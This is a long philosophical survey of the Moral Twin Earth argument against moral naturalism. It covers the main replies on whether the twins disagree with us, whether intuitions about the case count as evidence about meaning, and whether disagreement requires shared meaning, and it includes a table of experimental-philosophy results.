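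False starting beliefs may also matter less than he thinks. Kavetski borrows an example from Michael Rubin about twins whose moral inquiry ends in a theory that forbids helping others. Suppose someone saves an innocent person's life without sacrificing anything. We say she acted rightly, and these twins deny it. Rubin finds it obvious that we disagree with them, although their beliefs about helping seem as false as moral beliefs can be. The example isn't decisive, because the twins are also supposed to reason about people's well-being, and it is hard to picture them doing that while condemning all help. Still, it suggests that we can recognize a moral disagreement with people who started with very false moral beliefs.

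Even if Väyrynen blocks this argument, he doesn't show that the causal theory is true. An opponent can attack the theory without comparing two communities. Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, describes a single person who keeps her moral beliefs after recognizing that they don't match the facts that supposedly determine their content. Väyrynen thinks the twins add nothing to Hare's older argument about the missionary and the cannibals. We can ask directly whether moral words with the same role must have the same referent.

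### What would make the twins different

Väyrynen grants that the communities might diverge and asks what would follow. Other critics ask why they would diverge at all. Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the example is underdescribed and loses its force when we fill in the details.

In the notes to *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, Merli points out that the mechanisms that fix reference on Boyd's view are part of a community's practice. If the twins' practice were identical to ours and nothing else differed, both communities would eventually say exactly the same things. So their words can differ in reference only if their practices differ, and the question is by how much.

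Merli thinks a small difference between the twins and us wouldn't give our moral terms different referents. If a single family of properties can regulate all human moral judgements despite human disagreement, as Horgan and Timmons grant, it should also be able to regulate the judgements of twins who differ only slightly from us. A large difference could change the referent, but Merli thinks our intuitions become weaker and less significant as the cases become less like our own. He considers a series of worlds in which moral practice changes very slightly from one to the next. Somewhere in the series "right" would stop referring to rightness, though we would be inclined to say that it means the same in neighbouring worlds. He doubts that readers would have any useful reaction by that point.

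He also suggests that careful moral inquiry may have few stable end points. Views that mix consequentialist and deontological elements may fail under criticism, and someone who accepts that there is always some reason to promote the good may find it hard to stop short of consequentialism. So twins who began with very different beliefs might still arrive at Tc. This objection is harder to answer because Horgan and Timmons stipulate that both communities use equally good methods, which leaves only their starting points or circumstances to explain why they end up with different theories.

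The difference in temperament explains how the twins could reach different stable theories without any carelessness, since a species with stronger guilt and weaker sympathy would bring different judgements to reflective equilibrium. To rule this out, Merli would have to show that reflection nearly always leads to the same theory, which is itself a controversial claim in ethics. So the case looks possible, though its details matter more than Horgan and Timmons suggest.

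Levy (2011), in *Moore on Twin Earth*, also thinks that the case is underdescribed, and offers two readings. The twins don't disagree with us on either one, because they agree with us on the first and aren't making moral judgements at all on the second. He argues that the right reading depends on the facts that explain how they differ from us.

The twins' temperament could be spelled out in two ways. Suppose guilt torments them so badly that breaking a moral prohibition nearly always causes more misery than it prevents. A consequentialist on Earth could agree that such people ought to follow strict rules, and the twins would be applying our morality to a different psychology. Alternatively, suppose they feel so little sympathy that they call an act "W", their counterpart of "wrong", whenever it makes them feel guilty, regardless of its effect on anyone's welfare. Their rules would then look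 more like taboos than like morality.

Neither version fits all the stipulations. The Earthling and the twin are judging the same killing, and they agree that it would produce the most happiness, so a difference in circumstances can't reconcile their judgments. The twins also use their words to reason about people's well-being, which makes it hard to dismiss their rules as taboos. The stipulation that both communities use reliable methods of *moral* inquiry is less help, because on Levy's second reading the twins aren't engaged in moral inquiry at all.

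### Judging the case after inquiry is complete

Merli has a further argument for the case in which the communities do diverge. Suppose humans have completed their moral inquiry and settled on Tc, having considered and rejected something like Td. They are better placed than we are, so we have reason to respect their moral views. Merli thinks they would deny that the twins share their meaning of "right", and that we should therefore discard our intuition that the meaning is shared. Part of the reason we have that intuition now is that Tc and Td each seem to capture something true.

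Andrea Viggiano makes a similar argument in *Ethical Naturalism and Moral Twin Earth* (2008), which Kavetski discusses. Viggiano thinks that if educated people came to know that consequentialism is true, as they came to know the composition of water, we would say that twins who equate right acts with acts that obey certain rules are talking about something else.

It isn't clear why we would say this. People who rejected Td as a mistaken theory of rightness treated it as a theory of rightness, so they should regard anyone who accepts it as mistaken about the same subject. Rubin's twins raise a problem too. We have already ruled out a morality that forbids all help, yet we still seem to disagree with people who accept one. The stipulation about methods also means that the twins' best inquirers have considered something like Tc and rejected it just as carefully, so better inquiry on our side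 gives us no reason to defer only to our own successors.

Merli admits that his argument works only if the final theories are quite different. If they were similar, improved versions of ourselves would agree that the twins mean the same as we do. He doubts that two similar theories could both be stable in the end. If they could, he suggests, our present word "right" might be ambiguous between two senses, much as some philosophers distinguish its subjective and objective senses.

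### Translation without a shared referent

David Copp accepts that our moral terms and the twins' have different referents, and also that we and the twins disagree. In *Milk, honey, and the good life on moral Twin Earth* (2000), he argues that the case nevertheless does not threaten naturalism. He calls this a modest aim and concedes that naturalism still has difficulty accounting for the normativity of moral claims.

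As Kavetski presents the argument, "right" can be the best English translation of "R" even though the words refer to different properties. Consequentialists and deontologists agree about many acts, so the two words apply to many of the same ones, and a translator needs only a word that is similar enough. Copp allows that "right" and "R" differ in meaning in the sense that philosophers prefer, but says they mean the same in another sense.

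Ordinary translation often works like this. "River" is a good translation of the French word *fleuve*, even though *fleuve* applies only to rivers that flow into the sea. But the example also shows what is wrong with the proposal. The Marne is a tributary of the Seine, so an English speaker can truly say that it is a river and a French speaker can truly say that it isn't a *fleuve*. If we translate *fleuve* as "river", they seem to contradict each other, although they have nothing to disagree about.

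In *Copping out on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (2000) replied in the same issue of *Synthese* that Copp's efforts only make the difficulty for naturalists more obvious. According to Kavetski, they argue that a naturalist who lets moral words share a meaning but differ in reference has to accept some form of relativism. The stipulation about methods makes this harder to avoid. Since the twins have inquired as well as we have, Copp can't expect better reasoning to show that one side is wrong.

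Kavetski also doubts that overlap explains why we judge there is a disagreement. If it did, the judgement should disappear when the overlap does. He imagines twins whose final moral theory permits forced, unpaid labour, and says that we would still disagree with them. This isn't a very good test, because people who differ about slavery can agree about much else. Rubin's twins, who condemn all help, come closer to removing the overlap.

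Copp (2007) returned to the problem in *Referring to Moral Properties* and set a stricter requirement for naturalists. To avoid an ad hoc answer, they need a general theory of how predicates are related to properties, and this theory, together with the relevant facts, should determine which natural property each moral word ascribes. The translation argument doesn't provide such a theory, since it assumes that the twins' words have different referents.

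## Whether our judgement about the twins is evidence about meaning

Merli and Copp dispute what readers would say about the twins, or what follows from it. Dowell points out that such replies still assume, as Horgan and Timmons do, that what readers would say is evidence about the meaning of moral words. She rejects this assumption, even granting that readers judge exactly as Horgan and Timmons expect. If she is right, our judgements about Hare's missionary and Smith's rival community are not evidence about meaning either, and many theories lose the support they claim from agreeing with our reactions to such cases.

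### What competence would have to include

Horgan and Timmons compare the judgement about the twins to a speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical. But speakers have that sense about their own language, and no reader of the story speaks the twins' language. For the comparison to hold, a reader's competence in English would have to qualify her to say whether the twins' word "R" means the same as "right". Dowell asks what the reader would need to know to say that.

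She starts with "water", where a familiar picture of competence explains why our reactions might count. She calls it Intensionalism. For a term "a", it makes four claims:

1. Some set of properties F determines what "a" applies to in every environment.
2. A competent speaker knows this at least implicitly, in that she treats having F as what makes something an *a*.
3. So if a story stipulates that a thing has F, she will judge that it is an *a*.
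4. Her competence produces this judgement, so a theory of what "a" means has to respect it.

For "water", F is roughly the property of being the same liquid as most of what the speaker's community calls "water". Putnam's readers know that XYZ isn't that liquid, so they refuse to call it water, and their refusal is evidence of the rule they were following.

Dowell argues that a reader can consistently accept this evidence without accepting the judgement about the twins, because the two judgements are of different kinds. A reader who says that XYZ isn't water is using the word "water" to talk about a liquid, whereas a reader who says that "right" and "R" mean the same is talking about two words, one of them foreign. Even if she knows implicitly what makes an act right, she may not know which similarities between "right" and a foreign word would give them the same meaning.

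So the judgement about the twins is evidence only if competence with English moral terms requires knowing which similarities in use would make them mean the same as the terms of any rival, hypothetical language. Dowell calls the claim that competence requires this "Semantic Intensionalism". She thinks nobody would defend such a claim about "elm". People can talk to one another about elms all their lives without knowing what would make a word of an unknown language a word for elms.

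Putnam's visitors also report on a foreign word when they say what "water" means on Twin Earth, but they can infer its meaning from their own refusal to call XYZ water and the assumption that the locals, who call it "water" every day, aren't wrong. We can't rely on a similar assumption about the twins. If we assume that they aren't wrong to deny that the killing is "R", we have already decided whether they disagree with an Earthling who correctly calls it "right".

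### What children learn

Dowell takes a competent speaker to be someone who can use a language to communicate, coordinate and collect information, because a semantic theory has to explain those abilities. Children acquire them early, so competence can't require more than a young child could learn.

Her evidence comes mostly from Paul Bloom's *How Children Learn the Meanings of Words*. By the end of high school, the average child has learned about 60,000 words, roughly ten a day, many of them from a single encounter. In one experiment, researchers show children a familiar object and an unfamiliar one, then use a new word to ask for one of them. The children reliably pick the unfamiliar object, but unfamiliarity can't determine the word's extension in general, because the object is unfamiliar only on that occasion. Blind children learn words as quickly as sighted ones. A blind child may recognize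 water by its taste and feel and expect to find it in bathtubs and sippy cups, while a child who lives by the ocean recognizes it by sight. They can talk to each other about water even though neither could rely on the other's method of recognizing it.

Intensionalism requires children to learn a rule that works in every environment, and Dowell concludes that they don't. Semantic Intensionalism is even less plausible, because children learn moral words early. On that view, a child would need the skills of a field linguist translating an unknown language before she could competently call something wrong.

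This is strong evidence against knowledge that a speaker could put into words, but weaker evidence against implicit knowledge. Baker points out in *Intuitions about Disagreement Do Not Support the Normativity of Meaning* that we all follow grammatical rules we can't state, and that a three-year-old can be competent with "water" without being able to list what makes something water. A defender of Intensionalism could say that the blind child and the sighted child follow the same implicit rule and merely detect water differently. It is much harder to see why either child would have implicit knowledge about translating every possible language.

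### Whether we lose Putnam's result

Dowell finds a less demanding account of competence in Ruth Millikan's work. On Millikan's theory, people keep using an expression because its effect is useful to speakers and hearers, and this effect is its stabilizing function. The stabilizing function of an indicative sentence, for example, is to produce true beliefs in hearers. A term's extension is whatever the term has to correspond to when it works in the way that has kept it in use.

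Millikan illustrates the idea with beavers. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the others take cover. Taking cover serves a purpose only if there is danger, so the splash means danger, even though most splashes are false alarms.

Dowell infers that a competent speaker needs only a way of tracking a term's extension that works often enough in her usual surroundings to make the term worth using, even if it fails completely elsewhere. Whether "right" and "R" share a meaning depends on what has kept each word in use and on what each refers to. A speaker can be fully competent without knowing either, so she may feel certain that we disagree with the twins and be mistaken. Dowell adds that counting this feeling as evidence begs the question against a full externalist, who thinks that facts outside speakers' heads fix meaning.

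Millikan reaches Putnam's result without giving any weight to our reactions to XYZ. In 1750, people on Earth had various ways of recognizing water, and these agreed with one another because of H2O. XYZ had done nothing to keep the word "water" in use on Earth, so the word didn't apply to it. An Englishman would have called XYZ "water" if he had come across it, but Millikan doesn't count dispositions to apply a word in new circumstances where agreement would have a new cause. Millikan's argument also doesn't need Putnam's assumption that speakers share a rule about "the same liquid".

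So we can keep Putnam's conclusion but not his evidence for it, and the conclusion becomes only as secure as Millikan's theory. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* raises a doubt about theories of this type. If everyone agreed that "Gödel" refers to whoever proved the incompleteness theorem and used the name accordingly, but the name in fact referred to someone else, reference would explain nothing about how these people communicate. Explaining communication is Dowell's own test for a semantic theory. Kripke and Putnam avoid the problem because, for them, external facts matter only where speakers intend them to.

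Dowell could answer that on Millikan's theory a word can't drift so far from its use, since it has to correspond to its extension often enough to remain useful. But it isn't obvious what this implies about "right". Dowell notes that Millikan doesn't treat moral words as ordinary descriptive terms. If "right" and "R" both survive mainly because of how they affect what people do, Millikan's theory might give them the same meaning. Using the theory to defend Boyd requires assuming that moral words work like "water", which Horgan and Timmons deny.

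In a different reply, which the same paper reports, Mark van Roojen argues that a judgement can be evidence without coming from semantic competence. Translators have to decide whether a foreign word means "right", and they need more than competence in English to do so. The paper says Dowell is likely to answer that field linguists, not philosophers, are the experts here, and it expresses the hope that someone will poll them. A naturalist can hardly dismiss translators' practice, because Boyd himself appeals to it when he argues that human needs regulate moral language.

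Dowell has shown that the judgement about the twins isn't like a judgement about grammar, and that a theory of meaning may overrule it. Her stronger conclusion, that it has no evidential value, doesn't follow. She says that if we don't know what competence consists in, we shouldn't assume that such judgements are evidence, but for the same reason we shouldn't assume that they have no evidential value.

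### Explaining the judgement away

In *Unreliable Intuitions* (2013), Jorn Sonderholm gives a more specific reason to distrust our reaction to the twins. He makes a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by explaining why people would hold it whether or not it was true. His explanation of the reaction is compatible with Boyd's theory. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* (2015), Horgan and Timmons reply with an inference to the best explanation, arguing that we should trust our reactions to such cases when judging Boyd's theory.

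A debunking explanation would have to cover the whole pattern of our reactions. Baker compares Hare's cannibals with people who call green things "red" and red things "green". We would conclude that these people's colour words mean something different from ours, whereas we take the cannibals' "good" to mean good even though they use it very differently. So a general habit of assuming that foreigners share our concepts can't be the whole explanation.

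The practical role of moral words is a better candidate for explaining our reaction to the twins. People who guide their lives by a rival standard may strike us as opponents even if their words and ours refer to different things. This would explain why we have the reaction with "good" and not with "red", and Boyd could accept this explanation. But Horgan and Timmons can argue that the same role gives the words a shared meaning, so we can't tell from the reaction which explanation is right.

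Other critics accept that the twins don't disagree with us and try to explain why they seem to. Rubin (2014), in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, divides their explanations into two groups. In the first, readers overlook hidden details of the case, and in the second, their reaction merely reflects the limits of what they know. Levy's complaint that the case is underdescribed is close to the first, and Merli's appeal to people who have completed their moral inquiry is close to the second. Rubin argues that Horgan and Timmons's argument survives both.

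According to *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, part of his defence is that the case is compatible with substantive limits on what can count as a moral concept, such as a requirement that moral concepts track harms and benefits. This helps answer Levy, because the twins can care about harm and benefit and still believe that duty sometimes forbids the most beneficial act.

The appeal to our limited knowledge has a further weakness, because we don't know the final moral theory when we argue with our neighbours either, and we can still usually tell a moral disagreement from a confusion over words.

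### One thinker on two planets

*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* tries to avoid these problems by not relying on disagreement. It adapts Paul Boghossian's story about Peter, who moves from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth without noticing. According to externalists, Peter eventually has two "water" concepts but thinks he has one. He sees a lake on Twin Earth and thinks there is water in it, remembers that there was water in a lake on Earth, and concludes that there is water in both. If externalists are right, his first thought is about XYZ and his memory is about H2O, so he has equivocated and could not discover this by introspection.

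The new argument replaces Peter with Simon, who moves to a planet where "ought" has the same role in thought as it does here but a different property regulates it. Simon thinks that James, a local, did what he ought to do. He remembers that John, back on Earth, did what he ought to do, and concludes that each of them has done what he ought to do at least once. A causal theory of content implies that Simon equivocates too. But it seems highly plausible that he doesn't, and if he doesn't, the causal theory is wrong about "ought".

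The paper doesn't draw the same conclusion about "water", because it is less clear that Peter's reasoning is sound. What "water" refers to plausibly depends on its users' surroundings. Simon, however, doesn't seem to need to know which planet he comes from to work out what he ought to do.

Unlike Peter, Simon would notice something odd, since the locals apply "ought" to different acts than he does. But people on Earth also disagree about which acts it applies to, and we don't normally conclude that they have different concepts. Newcomers also often adopt the moral views around them, so Simon could pick up the local concept without realizing that it was new. Some philosophers accept that a person who has moved like this has both concepts but deny that he equivocates. Tyler Burge suggests that memory keeps the concept from the first premise in place when the person thinks the second. Jessica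 Brown objects that the concept a person uses would then depend on the order in which he thinks of the premises.

The argument avoids Dowell's objection as she states it. It does not require anyone to compare English with a foreign language or judge whether two communities disagree, so it does not need Semantic Intensionalism. It is also more plausible that thinkers have some authority over whether they are using one concept or two, since they rely on that authority whenever they draw a conclusion from two premises.

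Her externalism still applies to it, though. If facts outside Simon's head determine the content of his thoughts, he can be wrong about whether two of them have the same content, and so can we. A follower of Millikan could say that Simon equivocates without knowing it, just as Peter does.

The paper endorses an answer from Åsa Wikforss, who argues that content should explain how a person reasons. Simon reasons as if he had one concept, and saying that he has two doesn't explain why. Dowell should take this point seriously, given what she thinks theories of meaning are for. But it also applies to Peter, so anyone who uses it to defend the argument about "ought" also raises a problem for the causal account of "water".

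### What ordinary speakers say

No study appears to have tested the Moral Twin Earth story itself on ordinary speakers. The closest experiments concern disputes between people and extraterrestrials.

*Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, by Khoo and Knobe, starts from a 2011 study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues. Participants read about Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. An American student says this was morally wrong, and a second speaker says it was permissible. The second speaker is another American student, a member of a warrior culture in the Amazon, or an extraterrestrial with a radically different psychology. Participants then said how much they agreed that at least one speaker must be wrong. They tended to agree when both speakers were American, were near the midpoint for the Amazonian, and tended to disagree for the extraterrestrial.

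Khoo and Knobe wanted to know whether people who think that both speakers could be right still think that they disagree. They recruited paid online participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and gave each of them one story and one question, to be answered on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). In Experiment 1, with 248 participants, some rated whether at least one judgement must be incorrect, and others whether it was appropriate for one speaker to reject the other's claim by saying "No". Experiment 2, with 521 participants, replaced the question about saying "No" with a direct one about whether the two speakers disagree. Experiment 3, with 299, compared the extraterrestrial version of the moral dispute with a dispute over whether Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter.

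| Experiment and dispute | Mean for disagreement or rejection | Mean for "at least one must be incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| 1: same culture | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1: other culture | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 1: extraterrestrial | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 2: same culture | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 2: other culture | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 2: extraterrestrial | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 3: extraterrestrial, moral | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 3: extraterrestrial, Napoleon | 5.6 | 5.2 |

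The difference between the two questions was statistically significant for the extraterrestrial in every moral version. For the other two kinds of speaker it was significant only in the larger second experiment, and for Napoleon it was not significant. The difference seems to grow as the speakers become more foreign, but this trend was not significant in either experiment that could show it (p = 0.12 and p = 0.056).

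These results support half of what Horgan and Timmons say about readers. People do see a moral disagreement with a very alien speaker. But many don't seem to infer that one side must be wrong, which they should if they took "morally wrong" to refer to the same property for both speakers. It is hard to say how many, because the means for the extraterrestrial are close to the scale's midpoint, 4, and the answers varied widely. Participants may have been divided or just unsure.

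People also use the word "disagree" broadly. In *It's common sense*, Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer report two preregistered studies in which English speakers called a clash of intentions a disagreement even though the parties' beliefs didn't clash. So when people say that two speakers disagree, that alone is weak evidence that the speakers share a meaning.

Dowell has less reason to dismiss these data than the philosophers' judgement about the twins. She accepts speakers' judgements about appropriate uses of their own language, and whether Jim may say "No" to Sam is a question of that kind. Khoo and Knobe add that participants don't have to be right about morality, as long as they understand the English words.

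The experiments leave out most of what makes Moral Twin Earth a test of the causal theory. Participants learn nothing about which properties regulate the extraterrestrials' words, how carefully the extraterrestrials inquire, or whether moral judgements guide their actions. The extraterrestrials also use the English phrase "morally wrong", so the stories are open to the objection Dowell made to Smith's, that the description already assumes the word is the same.

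Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) argue in *Folk Moral Objectivism* that the design has other limitations, including the assumptions participants may make about the exotic speaker. A participant might suppose, for instance, that an extraterrestrial doesn't understand what a knife does to a human body. She could then answer that neither side need be incorrect because she thinks they are judging different acts. Sousa and colleagues hypothesize that people who see a harmful action as unjust think only the party who condemns it is correct.

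Research on whether people regard morality as objective doesn't settle the matter. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, a review of several dozen studies, reports that even in an early study known for showing objectivism, its researchers associated almost 30 per cent of answers on one measure and almost 50 per cent on another with subjectivism. Using a new survey design, Pölzler and Wright (2019) later found in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* that most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Horgan and Timmons can accept this, since they reject objective moral facts. Smith's version is more vulnerable, because he wants an account of "right" that is consistent with the objectivity of morality.

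*A dose of reality for moral twin earth* (Wisdom 2021) sets out to test a different part of Horgan and Timmons's argument. Wisdom takes the argument's core assumption to be that competent speakers uniformly treat words for natural kinds, such as "water", as rigid designators, and he presents evidence that English speakers are less uniform than this. Similarly, Tobia et al. (2017) found that people used two sets of criteria to categorize things in Twin Earth cases, whereas the standard reaction to Putnam's story would suggest that they go by deep causal properties alone.

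The two findings weaken the comparison with "water". Horgan and Timmons argue that if moral words worked like "water", we would react to the twins as we react to Putnam's story. If people have no single reaction to that story, it is less clear what we should expect them to say about the twins on the causal theory. But neither finding shows that people misjudge the twins, and the causal theory assigns "right" and "R" different referents whatever people say about XYZ.

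## Whether disagreement requires shared meaning

Suppose readers are right that we and the twins really disagree about the killing. Horgan and Timmons still need premise 5, which says that people can't disagree in an exchange like this unless they mean the same by their words. Elliott and Isserow report that naturalists now typically respond by questioning this premise. A naturalist who rejects it can keep the causal theory, accept that "right" and "R" refer to different properties, and still say that we disagree with the twins.

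Philosophers who take this line distinguish disputes from disagreements. A dispute is a conversation in which people seem to disagree, while a disagreement is a state that people can be in without ever speaking to each other. David Lewis, for example, disagreed with Hegel about philosophical method, though Hegel died more than a century before Lewis was born.

### Three ways to disagree about the killing

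The most familiar disagreements are between beliefs that can't both be true, as when one person thinks the shop shuts at five and another thinks it shuts at six. If the causal theory is correct, the exchange about the killing doesn't express a disagreement of this kind, because the Earthling says that the killing has C, the twin says that it lacks D, and both are right.

People can also disagree in attitude, when one person's wishes or plans rule out another's. The Earthling favours the killing and the twin opposes it, and the agent can't both kill and refrain, so their attitudes clash whatever their words refer to. But a clash of attitudes may not be enough for disagreement. Two passengers who each want the last seat on a bus can't both have it, yet they may not disagree about anything. The Earthling and the twin seem more like people who disagree, since they give opposite answers to the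 same question, what the agent is to do.

Finally, people who agree about everything else can argue over how to use a word. If the two populations met and began to share a language, they might argue about whether "right" should stand for C or for D. But that argument can't be their whole disagreement, since they seem to disagree before either has heard of the other.

Premise 5 is plausible only for the first of these, and only if the conflicting beliefs are the ones the speakers' sentences express.

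### Arguing about a racehorse

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, find the same inference in Hare, Smith, and Horgan and Timmons, and divide it into two steps. The first goes from the fact that two people disagree to the claim that their sentences, taken literally, conflict. The second goes from that conflict to the claim that they mean the same by their words. They largely accept the second step and reject the first. In their view, a disagreement requires only that the two people accept things that conflict, which may be beliefs, plans or desires, whether or not anyone puts the conflict into words.

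Their simplest example comes from chemistry. One person says that there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and another replies that there are two. On a common though contested theory, "one" and "two" literally mean "at least one" and "at least two", so both sentences are true. The speakers still disagree, because each conveys a different exact number. The example shows that people can disagree even when the literal meanings of their sentences don't conflict. But it doesn't show that they can disagree without shared meaning, because these two speakers mean the same by their words.

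As an example of disagreement without shared meaning, Plunkett and Sundell use a debate that the philosopher Peter Ludlow heard on sports radio, about whether a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century should include the racehorse Secretariat. Both sides know how fast he was and which races he won. Suppose one speaker always counts animals as athletes and the other never does, however much they learn about the horse. It is then natural to conclude that they mean different things by "athlete" and that each is saying something true. But each is also recommending a way of using the word, and these recommendations conflict. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. It can be worth having because people give a certain kind of esteem to whatever they call an athlete.

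Boyd could reply, as he could about Putnam and Nozick, that a single property regulates the callers' shared word and that one of them is wrong about horses. Plunkett and Sundell answer this with a dispute between dialects. A British and an American employee of a catering company are writing a menu. One says that the burgers come with chips and the other says that they don't, though both know that they come with what Americans call french fries. On any sensible theory of reference, "chips" has different meanings in the two dialects, yet the employees have something real to settle. The twins are at least as far from us as one dialect of English is from another, so Boyd can't use the reply that worked for the callers.

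Plunkett and Sundell then apply the idea to Moral Twin Earth. They suppose that "morally right" means something like "maximizes utility" on Earth and "accords with Kant's Categorical Imperative" on Twin Earth. If an Earthling and a Twin Earthling argue about lying to make people happy, both may be saying something true while disagreeing about which concept should guide how people treat one another and what they hold one another responsible for. This also answers the worry about people who never meet, since each population already has a view about which concept should play that role.

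That answer makes the dispute over a word almost irrelevant. It also attributes views about concepts to people who may have thought only about lying. The two populations clearly differ over how to act, and it isn't obvious that describing this as a difference over concepts adds anything.

Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge a limit to their proposal. Their account explains a dispute about "athlete" or "morally right" as one about how people *should* use the word. If the disputed word is "should", the explanation uses the concept in dispute. Perhaps, then, people who disagree about what they should do, all things considered, must share the concept "should". Plunkett and Sundell take this restricted version of the argument seriously, though they add that philosophers don't agree about which evaluative words are basic in this way.

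### What the speakers believe

Elliott and Isserow look for a conflict between beliefs that aren't about words. They defend analytic naturalism, on which a moral word refers to whatever best fits the role that ordinary moral thinking gives it. For the sake of argument, they accept that "obligatory" differs in both meaning and reference on the two planets. An Earthling says that giving to charity is obligatory, a twin says that it isn't, and both sentences are true. Their argument that the two probably disagree goes roughly as follows:

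1. People disagree when they have incompatible beliefs about the answer to some question. This depends on what they believe, whatever their sentences say.
2. A dispute can express a real disagreement even if the speakers misunderstand each other because they use a word differently.
3. It can do so even if everything they say is true.
4. The twins connect what they call "obligatory" with reasons and decisions in much the way we do.
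5. So the Earthling probably believes that there are especially weighty reasons to give to charity, apart from self-interest, and that people ought to give unless they have strong self-interested reasons not to. The twin probably denies both claims.
6. These beliefs are incompatible, and a person can have them without having either planet's moral concepts. So the Earthling and the twin probably disagree, and about something close to what they thought they were arguing about.

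Steps 2 and 3 rest on examples. In one, a visitor says it is fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, but by "conscious" he means "able to speak". A horrified woman misunderstands him, but they still disagree, because he thinks it permissible to torture a conscious being that can speak and she doesn't. In another, a match will start as soon as it rains. A man sees storm clouds to the east and says the match will begin soon. A woman answers that the wind is blowing from the west. Both remarks could be true if there are other clouds that neither has noticed, but she is plainly disagreeing with him.

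The account also explains why we don't disagree with the community whose "right" is about exercise. If one of its members denies that giving to charity is "obligatory", he implies that giving won't build muscle, and nothing follows about whether anyone has reason to give. This conflicts with none of our beliefs, so the dispute is merely verbal. The exercisers and the twins both mean something different from us, but only the twins' use of "obligatory" leads them to conclusions about reasons that we reject. This is an advantage, because the account now predicts when people who mean different things will still disagree.

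Boyd could use most of this. Step 4 is close to what Horgan and Timmons stipulate about the twins. Elliott and Isserow say that their defence would fail on a cruder version of naturalism, on which "obligatory" is only a label for a list of acts. Two communities with overlapping lists would then disagree only about labels.

The weak point is step 6, which requires the twins to share our concepts of a reason and of what someone ought to do, all things considered. A critic can extend the thought experiment to the words for these concepts and suppose that different properties fix what "ought" refers to on the two planets. Elliott and Isserow reply that the same reasoning applies. If the two populations connect all their evaluative words with the rest of the world in similar ways but apply the words to different acts, their theories will probably make incompatible claims about psychology or behaviour.

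This reply is less convincing than the original argument. The Earthling and the twin know the same facts about the killing, and they can also agree about how people on each planet think, feel and behave. If every evaluative word differs in reference, it is hard to say which of their remaining beliefs conflict. Elliott and Isserow seem to need at least one evaluative concept that both populations share.

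### The last "ought" before action

In *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, Merli proposes avoiding that requirement by combining naturalist realism about moral judgements with expressivism about what he calls, following Allan Gibbard, the last "ought" before action. Expressivism is the kind of noncognitivism on which a word's function is to express an attitude, such as a plan or an endorsement. On this proposal, "right" refers to C and "R" refers to D. But when the Earthling concludes that the agent ought to go ahead, all things considered, she is endorsing the killing rather than describing it. Her conflict with her twin is that the twin opposes it.

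The proposal depends on a distinction between judging that an act is right and deciding what to do. Merli thinks that even someone who always does what is right still has to answer whether doing so always makes sense. People who decide what to do by thinking about beauty or their own interest may have moral failings, but it isn't clear that they are incoherent. He compares moral verdicts with financial ones. "It would be financially crazy to take this trip!" can be a reason to stay at home, but a friend may say the same words to urge us to go anyway.

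*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual*, a 2026 reply to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, describes a similar gap in one person's thinking. Its example is a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what we call right and what the twins call "right". She still has to decide which knowledge to act on, and learning what the words mean wouldn't settle that.

Merli's proposal handles the case of the killing well, but it makes the disagreement depend on what people finally decide. Imagine an Earthling who thinks the killing is right and a twin who thinks it isn't "R". Both give morality no weight and decide everything by what is beautiful, and both find the killing ugly. They agree about what to do, whatever the circumstances, but many readers would probably say they still disagree about whether the killing is right. Merli has to deny this or explain it in some other way.

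Not every clash of attitudes is a moral disagreement, either. In *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, Björnsson and McPherson (2014) discuss a sports fan who disapproves of how her team has played. Her disapproval doesn't put her in moral disagreement with someone who thinks the team is morally beyond reproach. So anyone who explains moral disagreement by attitudes must say which attitudes are moral. Björnsson and McPherson report that Merli argued in 2008 that this problem weakens the Moral Twin Earth argument when noncognitivists use it, since they too must explain what makes the conflict with the twins a moral one.

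There may also be rivals to "ought" itself. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, asks what happens if someone knows that she ought to do one thing and ought* to do another, where "ought*" expresses a different but similar concept. Merli can say that the last "ought" is whichever one settles what she does, but it would then be little more than a name for her decision.

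### "What she said is false"

Horgan and Timmons can reply that all these proposals explain the wrong judgement. Readers think that the twins contradict us, not merely that they oppose us or have different views about reasons. If the Earthling says that the killing is right, the twin seems to deny the very thing she said.

Saying "No" is a poor test of whether speakers mean the same thing. As Plunkett and Sundell show, "Nope, Secretariat has not ever been an athlete" is good English, and its "not" behaves grammatically like any ordinary "not", even if the speakers mean different things by "athlete". A better test is whether the speakers would say "What she said is false", and would still say it after learning how the other side uses its words.

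After learning what "chips" means in Britain, the American caterer would admit that his colleague had said something true, but he could still oppose putting the word on the menu. Horgan and Timmons therefore need more than the claim that we and the twins would go on arguing after learning that different properties regulate our words, because the caterers would go on arguing too. They also need the Earthling to refuse to admit that the twin's sentence is true.

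Many readers will probably feel she would refuse. This intuition would favour Horgan and Timmons over all three proposals, since the twin's sentence may well be true on each of them. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, for several reasons.

People sometimes call a sentence false because of what it conveys beyond its literal meaning. Most chemistry teachers would mark "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom" as false, even if it literally means that there is at least one. Similarly, the Earthling may be rejecting what the twin conveys about how to act.

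The Earthling may also be rejecting something else the twin believes. Elliott and Isserow argue that at most one of the two populations' moral theories can be true, because they make incompatible claims about which acts people have weighty reasons to do. So the Earthling could correctly say that the twin believes something false, even if the twin's sentence is true. Plunkett and Sundell doubt that ordinary speakers have intuitions about such fine distinctions.

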